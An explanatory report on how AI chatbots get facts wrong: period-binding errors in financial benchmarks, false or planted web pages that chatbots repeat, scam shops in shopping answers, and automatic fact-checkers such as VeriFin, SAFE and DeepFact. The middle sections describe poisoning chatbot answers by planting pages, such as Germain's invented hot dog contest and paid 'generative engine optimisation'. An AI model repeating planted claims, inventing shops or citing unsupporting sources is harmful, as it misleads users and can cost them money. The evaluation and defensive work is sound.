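Companies choose their own accounting years, so "2023" can mean different months for different companies. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) asked models for 500 single figures from company reports. The best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with access to a financial database, answered 90.8% correctly. Of its 46 errors, 29 (63%) involved the wrong period.

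In one case, the question concerned the fiscal year that ended in March 2023. Claude queried the database for 2023, but the database labels fiscal years by the year they start in, so the correct label was 2022. Another question concerned the fourth quarter of fiscal 2015 at the gunmaker Smith & Wesson, whose fiscal year ends in April. A common mistake was to look up October to December 2015, months after that quarter had ended. Kim and Huang's explanation of this example also gets the dates slightly wrong, giving the quarter as January to March instead of February to April.

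Models can also retrieve the wrong forecast because each forecast has two dates, the period in which the company announced it and the period it covers. The database files forecasts by the period of announcement. In March 2021, the software company Domo forecast revenue of at least $56.5 million for the first quarter of its fiscal 2022. Models often looked under that quarter and returned $60 million, which came from a forecast that Domo announced later.

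The 63% applies to this database and may not apply to web search. Kim and Huang blame many of the errors on the database's labels, which its documentation didn't explain. They work for Daloopa, which sells the database, and the correct answers came from it. That gives the database an advantage in their comparison with web search. With web search, accuracy fell from 89.2% to 70.8% for GPT-5.2, from 90.6% to 69.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, and to 19.8% for Claude. Claude scored so low partly because its search tool returned only excerpts, and partly because it gave up on 55% of the questions, sometimes after the right answer had appeared in its results.

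Market data go out of date faster than company accounts. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on current prices, volumes and interest rates, and a program updates the correct answers every day. Over three days in September, 76 of the 109 correct answers changed at least once. Six recent models with ordinary web search, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, answered between 70.9% and 76.7% of the questions correctly. That is much higher than the 40% in FinDeepIndicator, but each LiveSearch question needs only one figure.

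According to Wang and colleagues, the models usually searched enough and compared two or three pages, but the figure on those pages didn't quite match the one in the question. For example, if a company splits each $100 share into two, the price drops to about $50 although nobody has lost anything. Data services publish adjusted prices that remove these drops, but they use different methods, so two sites can give different prices for the same share on the same day. If a chatbot takes the price from one site but the question's definition comes from another, its answer will be wrong even though the data is accurate.

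The models also calculated figures that they could have looked up. When a question asked for the total value of a US share's trading that day, they multiplied the number of shares traded by the closing price. The multiplication was correct, but it assumed that every share sold at the closing price. If a million shares sold at $10 in the morning and another million at $12 just before the close, the value traded would be $22 million, but this method would give $24 million.

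Even "latest" can mean different things. For a Hong Kong share that rarely trades, in LiveSearch it means the last day on which someone traded the share, while public websites show the latest calendar day, with a volume of zero. Some of the distinctions are too fine to matter to most people. In one question about a Chinese government bond, models failed if they took a yield of 1.247% from a data aggregator, because the official figure was 1.2439%.

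Units can change without warning on the page. In Form 13F reports, managers gave values in thousands of dollars until January 3, 2023, and have given them in dollars since. A holding listed as 5,000 in one report and 5,000,000 in the next may be worth the same amount.

The same system can make one of these errors in one run and avoid it in the next. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (Galeone, Park and colleagues, November 2026) is a case study of a research agent that is based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and comes with a publicly available finance benchmark. The agent answered the same 18 questions seven times, with nothing changed between runs, and met between 105 and 123 of 149 requirements (70% to 83%) each time. On a question about Amazon, it opened the filing for the wrong period in six of the seven runs. It made the same mistake on questions about three other companies in only some of the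 runs.

In a smaller set of nine questions, the agent failed one question three times, apparently for different reasons. In one run it rounded 60.41 basis points to 60, an error of 0.7% where the scoring allowed 0.5%. In another it divided by the revenue of one part of the business instead of the whole company's. Nine questions and one agent are too few to show how common each error is. But the results show that repeating a question can expose an unstable answer, although the Amazon error would probably have gone unnoticed even after several repeats.

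### What running code fixes

Language models predict text, so they can make mistakes when multiplying long numbers or adding up a column. If the model writes a short program instead, the computer does the arithmetic exactly and gets the same result every time. The program also lists its inputs, which makes the calculation easier to check than a bare result. Code can also keep full precision through the intermediate steps, which avoids errors from rounding too early.

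But the model still chooses the numbers and the formula. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) points out that a program written by a model can carry out the wrong computation. If the program divides IBM's 2020 liabilities by its 2019 assets, the arithmetic will be correct but the ratio will be wrong. The program will run without an error message because the numbers don't include the year they belong to.

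A program can also apply the wrong procedure to the right data, which may be why technical indicators remained difficult for agents that could run Python. For example, a 20-day moving average is normally the mean of the last 20 closing prices. A program that goes back 20 calendar days will find only about 14 prices, because markets close at weekends, and average those instead.

Finally, the model has to report the program's result in words, and it can still round too far, drop a minus sign or write "million" for "billion". It can also mislabel the result, for example by calling the Meta ratio a share of the US market.

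Checks built into the program can expose some input errors. A company's assets should equal its liabilities plus its equity (the owners' share), so a program that also retrieves equity could detect when liabilities and assets come from different years. To catch most binding errors, though, the software needs information about what each number means.

### Checking numbers against tagged filings

For US company accounts, this information often exists in machine-readable form. In a format called XBRL, companies attach tags to the figures in their filings that identify the accounting concept, the period and the unit. VeriFin uses these tags to check an answer that a model has already given. Take a question about Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025:

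1. A language model interprets the question and proposes which figures, period, unit and formula the answer requires.
2. Software looks for tagged figures that match. Here it finds $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling, general and administrative expenses.
3. The software looks for a formula that doesn't depend on the answer it is checking. It accepts one stated in the question, one built into the filing's tags, one from a list of standard definitions, or one in the filing's text.
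4. A program called a solver calculates the result, $62,151 million, and compares it with the answer. The difference may be no more than half of the last digit that the filing reports, which is $0.5 million here.

VeriFin then accepts the answer, rejects it, or gives no verdict if it can't find the figures or the formula. If a chatbot had answered $57,467 million, Apple's total for the previous year, a search of the filing would find that number, but VeriFin would reject the answer.

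Hall and colleagues tested the system on answers from six models to three sets of questions, 18 combinations in all. It accepted no answers known to be wrong. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the six models, beside those of a judge model that simply read the evidence and decided.

| Question set | Wrong answers accepted by the judge model | Wrong answers accepted by VeriFin | Correct answers accepted by VeriFin | Correct answers rejected by VeriFin | No verdict from VeriFin |
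|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling (600 questions) | 1 | 0 | 560 | 37 | 0 |
| FinanceBench (67) | 9 | 0 | 34 | 6 | 20 |
| TAT-DQA (403) | 31 | 0 | 282 | 28 | 80 |

An answer that VeriFin accepts is therefore very likely to be right, but a rejection is much weaker evidence that an answer is wrong. Only about three of GPT-5.5's answers in the first set were wrong, so more than nine out of ten rejections were mistakes. Of the correct answers that a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave in that set, VeriFin accepted 35 and rejected 73. Some of these false alarms were binding errors by the checker. In one, it compared a correct answer for fiscal 2025 with figures for 2026.

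The first set also suits VeriFin unusually well because Hall and colleagues built it from the calculations in the filings' own tags, and VeriFin can take its formulas from the same tags. Of the 59 financial measures on VeriFin's list, 19 were specific to FinanceBench. The FinanceBench sample is also small. With two of the models, VeriFin accepted only ten correct answers, so its true accuracy on accepted answers could be as low as 69%.

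VeriFin could still accept a wrong answer if the model that interprets the question makes the same mistake as the chatbot. If both took "the Point72 group" to mean one firm, for example, their figures would match. VeriFin cannot check that particular case, though, because it works with the tags in company accounts, and Form 13F reports use a different format.

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a less strict approach that also covers text and untagged tables. The system splits an answer into claims and sorts them into six types, including single figures, comparisons and calculated figures. For a calculated figure such as a gross margin, it picks one of 47 standard formulas, retrieves the inputs from table cells and repeats the calculation, allowing a 0.5% difference for rounding. It then rewrites the claims that fail and adds a citation to the exact cell or paragraph.

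On a test set of 1,200 answers, a small version of the detector caught 90.2% of the unsupported or contradicted claims, and 92.7% of its warnings were right. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 91.4%. The answers came from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, models that were already old when the paper appeared. On answers from two other models of that generation, the F1 score fell to about 88%.

Small errors are harder to catch. The detector found only 71.4% of errors in which the wrong value was within 5% of the right one. Binding errors can easily be that small, because neighboring lines and consecutive periods often have similar values. Claude's figure for ExxonMobil's debt, for example, was off by only 1.3%.

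Correcting claims also did not produce more correct answers on one set of questions about company earnings reports. GPT-4o made unsupported claims 18.6% of the time. Giving it the same search results as FinGround cut this to 11.3%, and the full FinGround system cut it by about another two-thirds, to 3.6%. But GPT-4o answered 75.8% of the questions correctly with those search results, and the full system answered 75.1% correctly.

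Guo and colleagues also had 24 financial analysts use FinGround for four weeks, on 1,847 questions. The analysts reported 27 errors that it had missed, just over half of them involving calculated figures, and they probably overlooked others. The analysts strongly preferred citations that gave the table, row and column to ones that gave only a paragraph, because they could check a figure in seconds instead of minutes. A reader is also most likely to notice that a number belongs to the wrong year or line by looking at the row and column headings.

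## False and planted web pages: accurate summaries of bad sources

Checking a figure against a company's filing works because the filing is a reliable source. On the open web, a chatbot can mislead the reader by accurately reporting a false page. An audit that only compares answers with the pages they cite would miss the error.

BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain deliberately planted a false web page, as he describes in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published an article on his personal website ranking the best hot dog eaters among technology journalists, with himself first, based on a South Dakota contest that never happened. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim when people asked about the subject.

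Google and OpenAI told Germain they already knew about the problem and were working on it. The problem remained at the time of the Scientific American interview. When the host searched Google for another of Germain's inventions, traffic police who excel at hula-hooping, the AI Overview described a sergeant in Portland who used hoops to direct traffic.

We can't tell from a joke like this how often planted claims succeed, and a rival attempt by Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider failed. She claimed in an article that she had won a later contest, but the AI still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because other pages had mentioned his claim by then, including a BBC article that called it false.

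Germain also found AI answers about a medical product that relied on a fake study a company had put online, and financial advice taken from sponsored content. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) describes firms that sell this kind of influence as "generative engine optimisation", which means writing content that AI systems will readily use. Honest businesses can use the same service, so a page written for chatbots isn't necessarily false.

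### Scam shops

In September 2026 Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands. Landymore (2026) reported the results in November in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

Podqi's count of risky sites included shops that impersonated a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned addresses, according to the Russian news story *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026). An abandoned address is harmless until a fraudster buys it and opens a fake shop there, which old chatbot answers may still link to.

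Podqi found that about 9% of all 6,795 answers mentioned a risky site, including answers that advised against it. Of the answers that mentioned one, 57% recommended it, 34% named it without comment and 9% warned the shopper, so roughly one in 20 of all answers recommended a risky site.

Risky sites appeared most often in answers to questions about international delivery and regional shops, at 16%. In some of these answers, the chatbots invented regional shops for brands that had none, so the errors didn't come from accurately summarizing a false page. In another case, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine. If the site made the same claims, Perplexity's answer was an accurate summary of a scam site.

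Podqi sells protection against the problem it measured, and it wrote the questions itself. Its results don't show how many real shoppers followed such links or lost money. The share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month, so the percentages may already be out of date.

Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* gives a much lower figure, although Netcraft also sells security services. It found malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 answers from four chatbots. The answers contained about seven links each, and 0.28% of all the links were malicious. But Netcraft asked about the login pages of some of the world's largest banks and retail brands, and in Podqi's test, risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for small ones. Netcraft also looked for phishing sites and malware, a narrower category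 than Podqi's.

A bad recommendation can directly lose the buyer money if the software also places the order. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a test in which nine models shopped 6,156 times. They bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, but Claude Opus never did, so the average is a poor guide to how any one model behaves.

### Scoring the source separately

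Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, measured the quality of the chatbots' sources and whether those sources supported the answers. They took 100 claims that fact checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They put each claim to four chatbots in six ways, three as a user who wanted to check the claim and three as a user who believed it.

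To score credibility, the researchers looked up the cited sites in Media Bias/Fact Check, which rated about 8,000 sites, and in a list of fact-checking organizations. They classed government sites and research publications as credible and social media as mixed, and left unrated sites out of the credibility rates. To score support, they had a judge model split each answer into claims and compare each claim with the most relevant passages from the cited pages.

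| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources per answer | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Credible sources | 75% | 71% | 86% | 80% |
| Non-credible sources | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Answers citing a disinformation site | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |
| Claims supported by any cited page | 83% | 85% | 86% | 74% |
| Claims supported by a credible page | 77% | 75% | 81% | 72% |

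Perplexity's sources were much more credible than GPT-5's, although the two chatbots' sources supported their answers about equally well. GPT-5 cited more than three times as many sources per answer as Perplexity, which gave it more chances to include a bad one. Qwen's sources were the second most credible but supported its answers the least.

The difference between the last two rows doesn't measure the share of claims that rested on bad sources. For Qwen's answers on health, the score for credible pages (81%) was higher than the score for all pages (77%), which would be impossible if the first were simply part of the second. The judge model assessed each type of source separately, and its verdicts may not have been consistent.

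Qwen rarely cited non-credible sources, but when it did, about 60% of the facts in the answer relied on them. The averages therefore understate how heavily those answers relied on such sources.

The four chatbots cited disinformation sources about 130 times on the war in Ukraine, and around three quarters of those citations were linked to Russian propaganda outlets. GPT-4o had the highest share of sources on the war rated non-credible, at 4.6%. It also cited slightly more non-credible sources for users who believed a claim than for users checking one, 2.7% against 1.8%, but a difference that small could be chance.

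GPT-5's sources were more credible when it reasoned at length before answering (86% compared with 70%). But the system selected automatically when to do this, and did so in only 58 of 600 conversations. Better sources may have been available for those questions.

Neither score records whether the chatbot accepted the false claim, since it might cite a propaganda site to rebut it. NewsGuard's audits measure whether chatbots repeat falsehoods. According to The Decoder, ten leading chatbots did so in 35% of their responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the increase partly to web access. The fall in refusals mentioned earlier also explains a good part of it, since the false share of the prompts that chatbots answered rose only from about 26% to 35%.

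### Before and after a correction

A false story may circulate for days before anyone publishes a correction. Until then, a search may find only pages that repeat the story, and the best answer may be that nothing reliable confirms it. After the correction is published, the chatbot has to find it and give it more weight than the pages that repeat the story. Full Fact's trial, reported in August 2026, covered both periods.

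After Full Fact published its articles, some chatbots gave corrected answers, but several models still gave misinformation, so putting an accurate page online wasn't enough to correct them all. The trial can't show how much the articles helped, because the models and the rest of the web were changing too. A set of false claims that nobody had corrected would have made a useful comparison.

Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane after passenger was nearly sucked out* is about an AI-generated picture of a broken cabin window that didn't match real photos of the damage. Because the incident was real, a chatbot that searched for it could find accurate reports and wrongly treat them as confirmation that the picture was genuine.

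Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* describes an earlier test in which Google's software repeated a caption that Full Fact had already debunked. Social media users had claimed that a video showed asylum seekers arriving in Dover, but it appeared to show a beach in Goa. The overview said the crowd was on Dover Beach. Google argued that its overviews were not the source of the problem. That is fair about the original caption, but people who search for a picture to find out where it came from need more reliable information than the caption.

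### Why thinly covered subjects are exposed

When a chatbot retrieves a planted page, it can usually also draw on other pages and on the model's training. A false report that Germany won Euro 2024, for example, would conflict with thousands of match reports and probably with what the model learned in training. That protection is limited, since GPT-4o followed altered passages in most of the ClashEval test cases where its memory was right.

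The hot dog contest had neither protection. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's search data for the topic was a flat line, so the page had little competition. Pages about small brands, local issues and breaking news can also face little competition, though these cases are less extreme. Huo cites a working paper by University of Zurich researcher Morgan Wack, which found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

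Fake sites can also take the place of a good source that disappears. After Russell & Bromley stopped being an independent retailer, scammers set up convincing copies of its shop. Android Authority reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found cloned shops in ChatGPT's shopping results.

In extreme cases, AI models recommend companies that don't exist. In an experiment by the marketing agency Fractl, reported by ConsumerAffairs (2026), they recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs, so getting the same name every time doesn't prove that the company is real. About half of the suggested brands changed when the researchers asked the same question twice.

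Ahrefs, a marketing-software company, describes a similar test in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*. It invented a brand and gave it an official FAQ, which was contradicted by a false article on Medium, a site where anyone can publish. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all repeated the article's claims about who had founded the brand and where it was based. They should have given the official page more weight on those points. That page would deserve less trust on whether the brand's products were the best, and Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT often relied on companies that had ranked themselves first.

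### Many pages, one origin

Five chatbots agreed about the invented brand's founder, but they were all repeating one article. Agreement between web pages can be just as empty. Suppose a page is four times as likely to make a claim if the claim is true as if it is false. For a reader who starts out undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, the evidence adds up like this:

$$\text{odds after reading} = \text{odds before} \times L^{k}$$

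Here $L$ is 4, and $k$ is the number of pages whose authors researched the claim independently. Three such pages give odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of about 98%. If two of the three were copied from the first, $k$ is 1 and the probability is only 80%, although the reader still sees three pages and the chatbot may link to all of them.

Repetition is even weaker evidence when a claim is planted. Someone paid to spread a claim will publish it whether it is true or false, so $L$ is 1 and any number of copies leaves the odds unchanged.

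Huo describes a case from a test that NPR, the American public radio network, ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. A network of pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated *Le Point*, so the false story appeared in many places under a respected magazine's name.

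Chatbots can sometimes trace a claim to its origin. In the same test, when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited petition data. Knowing the likely origin of a number is much more useful to a reader than knowing how many sites repeat it.

### What ranking, warnings and source lists can do

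Search engines can rank reputable pages above doubtful ones, which helps if reputable pages on the subject exist. Google objected that the questions in NPR's test were rare and unlike normal use. This is a reasonable objection if the test is meant to estimate how often ordinary users see falsehoods, but rare questions are also the ones on which a planted page competes with the fewest other pages.

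A model can sometimes challenge false claims in its search results. In NPR's test, six chatbots correctly debunked false stories from Russia, China and Iran about three quarters of the time. They cited state-linked sites about as often as search engines listed them, but left the falsehoods unchallenged less often than the search engines did. The comparison is rough because a search engine failed only if every relevant result on its first page repeated the falsehood. That lenient standard favored the search engines, though including Russia's Yandex as one of the four may have counted against them.

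Companies also fix individual answers after complaints. Microsoft's Bing no longer produces AI summaries for the failed queries that NPR reported to it. Such fixes protect people who later ask the same question, but they don't help with new falsehoods.

Warnings work only if the system detects a problem and the reader sees the warning in time. ChatGPT was the best of the three chatbots in Podqi's test at warning about risky sites, but it did so in only 24% of the answers that contained them. Meta AI gave the false story about Ukrainian soldiers and the name of a real magazine in its first paragraph, but didn't say until the sixth that it had found no official confirmation.

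A stricter approach is to let the chatbot use only approved sources. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* offers some support for this. It reports that models checked claims much better when researchers gave them carefully selected evidence, while extra reasoning helped very little and web search was not enough. But selected evidence helps only when someone has already investigated the claim, which is unlikely for a topic as obscure as hot dog contests in South Dakota.

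Strict lists also exclude correct information from small sources. For all four chatbots in the study by Vykopal and colleagues, the share of claims with credible support was lowest on local issues, at 53% to 67%. Some of the sources cited on those issues were probably poor, but others may have had no rating. A village council's website may be the best source for the date of a local meeting but appear on no list. Vykopal and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings can also reflect regional and cultural biases.

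Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR about false stories whose only correction was in Turkish. A chatbot found the correction and summarized it in English. Restricting the chatbot to a list of mainly well-known English-language outlets could have excluded that page and left only the pages that repeated the falsehood.

Lists also rate whole sites, even when the error is on a single page. Approving Medium would let in the false article about Ahrefs' brand, and banning it would remove every accurate article there. For a payment page or a drug dose, where a mistake can be harmful and good sources exist, a strict list seems worth using even if it excludes some accurate pages. For local questions where the only source is an unrated page, it makes more sense to keep the page and tell the reader that there is no other source.

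## Automatic fact-checkers: splitting an answer into claims and testing each one

An expert can take hours to check a single claim in a deep research report, and one report can contain hundreds of claims, according to *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have therefore written programs to do the checking. The audit of Google's AI Overviews and PwC's tests of research agents both used such programs, so some of the failures they counted may be mistakes by the programs.

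### The common method

Most of these programs work in roughly the same way:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that can be checked one at a time.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "She won it again in 2019" becomes a sentence with the winner's name and the name of the prize.
3. It drops text that needs no check, such as opinions and introductory remarks.
4. Software fetches evidence, either the pages that the answer cites or the results of a new search.
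5. A judge model reads the claim and the evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
6. Software combines the verdicts, usually into the share of claims that have support.

Splitting is useful because one sentence often contains several facts. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

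### How splitting can change a sentence

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes a good example of a split. According to the original sentence, 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women with two copies of a gene variant called HFE C282Y have documented disease from iron overload. The first row of the table keeps that meaning, and the other two show how a split could go wrong.

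| Claims after splitting | Effect |
|---|---|
| 28.4% of men with two copies of the variant have the disease. 1.2% of women with two copies have it. | The meaning stays the same |
| 28.4% of men have the disease. 1.2% of women have it. | The claims now cover everyone, so a correct sentence fails |
| The figures are for people with two copies of the variant. The proportions are 28.4% and 1.2%. | Neither claim links a figure to a sex, so a sentence with the figures swapped would pass |

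The third row is more worrying because the split removes the binding, so the checker can no longer detect a binding error. Splitting can also remove causes. If "sales fell because of the strike" becomes "sales fell" and "there was a strike", both claims can pass even if the strike did not cause the drop.

Huang and colleagues avoid this by checking whole sentences and failing any sentence that contains an unsupported part. This keeps each number with the thing it describes but loses the finer detail that Min and colleagues wanted.

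### FActScore and SAFE

For FActScore, people used Wikipedia to check biographies written by three chatbots, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Wikipedia supported 58% of the facts from ChatGPT and 71% of those from Perplexity, which could search the web. Perplexity's citations did not help identify which sentences were right, as they appeared in 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones.

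Min and colleagues then automated the checking and reported scores within two percentage points of the human ones. But no single version of their program was that accurate for all three chatbots. The version that was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT was off by 9.9 for Perplexity, and nobody could have picked the best version for each chatbot without already having the human scores.

An accurate average also doesn't mean the individual verdicts are right, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. A judge that guessed at random would have missed ChatGPT's true score by only 8.3 points, because that score was close to 50%.

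SAFE, a 2024 system, replaced the fixed source with Google searches. It splits an answer into single facts, writes a series of queries for each one, and has a judge model decide whether the excerpts in the search results support it. It can therefore check subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

Changing the source makes little difference on some subjects. For *FactAlign* (2024), another team replaced Google with a Wikipedia search to save money. The modified checker's counts of supported facts still correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and its counts of unsupported facts at 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Huang and colleagues later found that SAFE did much worse on research reports.

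### SourceCheckup

SourceCheckup doesn't search for new evidence. It tests medical answers against the sources they cite. Three of its developers also ran the ClashEval experiments.

GPT-4 wrote one question from each of 1,200 web pages, taken in equal numbers from the Mayo Clinic, the doctors' reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum. Five models answered the questions and listed their sources. GPT-4 then split the answers into statements and compared each statement with every source in the same answer. A statement passed if any of those sources supported it, even if the link appeared beside a different sentence.

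GPT-4 with web search did best. Over 99% of its links worked, but its sources supported only 69% of its statements, and only 54% of its answers were fully supported. Without search, 69% of its links worked and 23% of its answers were fully supported. The final version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature Communications* and covers seven models and 58,000 statement-source pairs. GPT-4o with search had a similar result, with about 30% of its statements unsupported.

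Doctors checked several of the steps. One doctor compared 330 extracted statements with the 72 sampled answers they came from. All 330 appeared in the answers, though the split had missed six others. Three doctors then judged whether the source supported the statement in each of 284 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88.0% of the time, while any two doctors agreed with each other 85.2% of the time on average.

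That makes GPT-4 look slightly better than a doctor, but its score comes from agreeing with the majority of three doctors, a steadier standard than the single colleague each doctor was compared with. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors 81% to 88% of the time, averaging about 85%, so it did about as well as a doctor. The paper describes the doctors as scoring GPT-4's decisions, so they may have seen its verdicts first, which could have raised the agreement.

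In a further check, doctors agreed with the program on 105 of 110 statements it had marked as unsupported in answers from GPT-4 with search. False alarms were therefore rare in that sample, but the check couldn't measure how many unsupported statements the program had missed.

A newer medical checker scored higher on what seems to be an easier task. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports on a study by Shin and others, in which three models with web search wrote 270 cardiology reviews containing 8,050 references. GPT-5.5 got 11.5% of its references wrong, Claude Opus 4.8 got 29.2% wrong and Gemini 3.5 Flash got 29.6% wrong. Only 0.6% of the errors were fabricated references, while 77% were references with a real database number that led to a different article from the one cited.

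A checker based on a language model caught 60 of 62 faulty references in a sample of 270 and cleared 98.6% of the good ones, with about three false alarms. The main error in the study was a mismatch between a reference and its number, which a checker can detect without judging whether the paper supports the claim. Yesil Science describes the problem differently, as real papers cited for claims they don't contain.

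Exact quotations can also reduce the judge's work, because ordinary software can check whether they appear in the source. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models could support their clinical claims with such quotations. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 24.9% of the time, largely because it misquoted. Claude Opus 5 copied the words correctly but didn't always quote enough to support the whole claim.

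### DeepFact and the experts who missed errors

To test a checker, researchers need claims whose correct verdicts they already know, and they usually get those verdicts from experts. Huang and colleagues tested the experts too. They recruited PhD-level specialists and had each propose six research questions in a field where they had published. Each specialist then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the sentences were hidden test items with known answers. Most were real sentences the researchers had altered to include an error, such as a reversed cause or a missing qualification.

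Working alone, the experts judged 87 of the 143 test items correctly, or 60.8%. They missed at least 33 of the 120 altered items, since at most 23 of their 56 mistakes could have been on unaltered ones. The 60.8% can't be taken as experts' accuracy on an ordinary report, because so many of the test items were altered that someone who rejected every item would have scored 84%.

Next, the experts reviewed a checking program's verdicts and reasons wherever it disagreed with the current label. After three rounds with increasingly strong programs, they got 90.9% right. Some of that gain may have come from looking at the same claims again, but the experts didn't just copy the program. In the first round, they accepted its correction in 32 of the 40 cases where it was right and they had been wrong, and kept their own answer in 19 of the 23 cases where they had been right and it was wrong. The review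 didn't correct any of the 16 cases where both were wrong, because it covered only disagreements.

The resulting benchmark has 944 claims from 20 reports and took more than 400 hours of expert work. Huang and colleagues' checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context and plans several searches. It summarizes the documents it finds, then queries each one for details that the summary left out. If there is still too little evidence and the budget allows, it searches again.

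The table gives results on the 621 test claims, with GPT-4.1 as the underlying model. GPT-Researcher is a deep research system that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking.

| Checker | Correct verdicts | Supported claims it accepted | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
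| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 88.2% | $1.16 |

Huang and colleagues' figures imply that about 60% of the test claims were supported, so a program that approved every claim would have beaten SAFE. SAFE rejected more than half of the supported claims. The evidence for a research claim is often spread across a paper, and a checker that reads only search excerpts tends to label a claim "unsupported" when it finds no evidence in them. GPT-Researcher, by contrast, accepted nearly all the supported claims but also most of the unsupported ones.

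DeepFact-Eval's accuracy rose to 87.2% with GPT-5. Even with the older model, checking a 100-claim report one claim at a time would cost $116.

DeepFact-Eval also had an advantage in this test, because experts had revised the labels in response to its arguments in two of the three rounds. Its results on older benchmarks are useful because those benchmarks were built without it. It agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims. Huang and colleagues then reviewed the disagreements, concluded that many of the labels were faulty or ambiguous, and raised the estimate to 94.7%. But the review could only raise the score, because they didn't check for cases where the program and the label agreed and were both wrong.

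### Is the claim supported, and is it true?

SourceCheckup tests whether the cited pages support a claim, while SAFE and DeepFact-Eval test whether the claim is true, as far as their own searches can show.

Either method can pass a claim that the other rejects. SourceCheckup's method would have failed the unsourced claim about Coachella tickets in Google's overview, while SAFE might have found the ticket seller's site and passed it. Claims about Thomas Germain's invented hot dog contest would pass SourceCheckup. SAFE should reject them, but its own search could easily lead back to Germain's page.

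DeepFact-Eval compares several documents, so a single bad page affects it less. It still can't settle a question if the published research doesn't address it or has conflicting findings.

A reader can still be wrong to rely on a claim that passes both tests. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, therefore also considers whether a source suits the reader's situation and what the reader intends to do. In law, a real and accurately described judgment may not apply to the case at hand. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) scores applicability separately for Chinese legal reports. Its judge model agreed closely with a legal expert across existence, accuracy and applicability, with a kappa of 0.82 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

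### How often judge models are wrong

PwC researchers, including several from the study of research agents, compared eight judge models in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). They wrote one long report on subjects from Amtrak to black holes and altered about 60% of its claims. One altered claim called a Taylor series a finite sum and cited a textbook that defines it as infinite. Only 18.4% of the 624 citations supported their claims.

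The judges rejected between 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of change. They were much worse at recognizing good citations. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected 18% of them and gpt-oss-120b rejected 47%. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but the differences in overall accuracy in judging support were small enough to be due to chance.

These rates are rough because they come from a single report with only about 115 good citations. Six language models proposed the labels used as the correct answers, and a person then reviewed them. Two of the six models were also among the judges being tested.

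An automatic checker's measured accuracy also depends on which person it is compared with. For *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators labelled about 100 claims each. Grok 4.1 Fast, the model that judged Google's AI Overviews, agreed with one annotator 80.4% of the time and with the other 90.1%. Errors can also come from the software around a model. For example, repairs to NumTrace's scorer raised Claude's binding score by 23 points.

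### Correcting a measured failure rate

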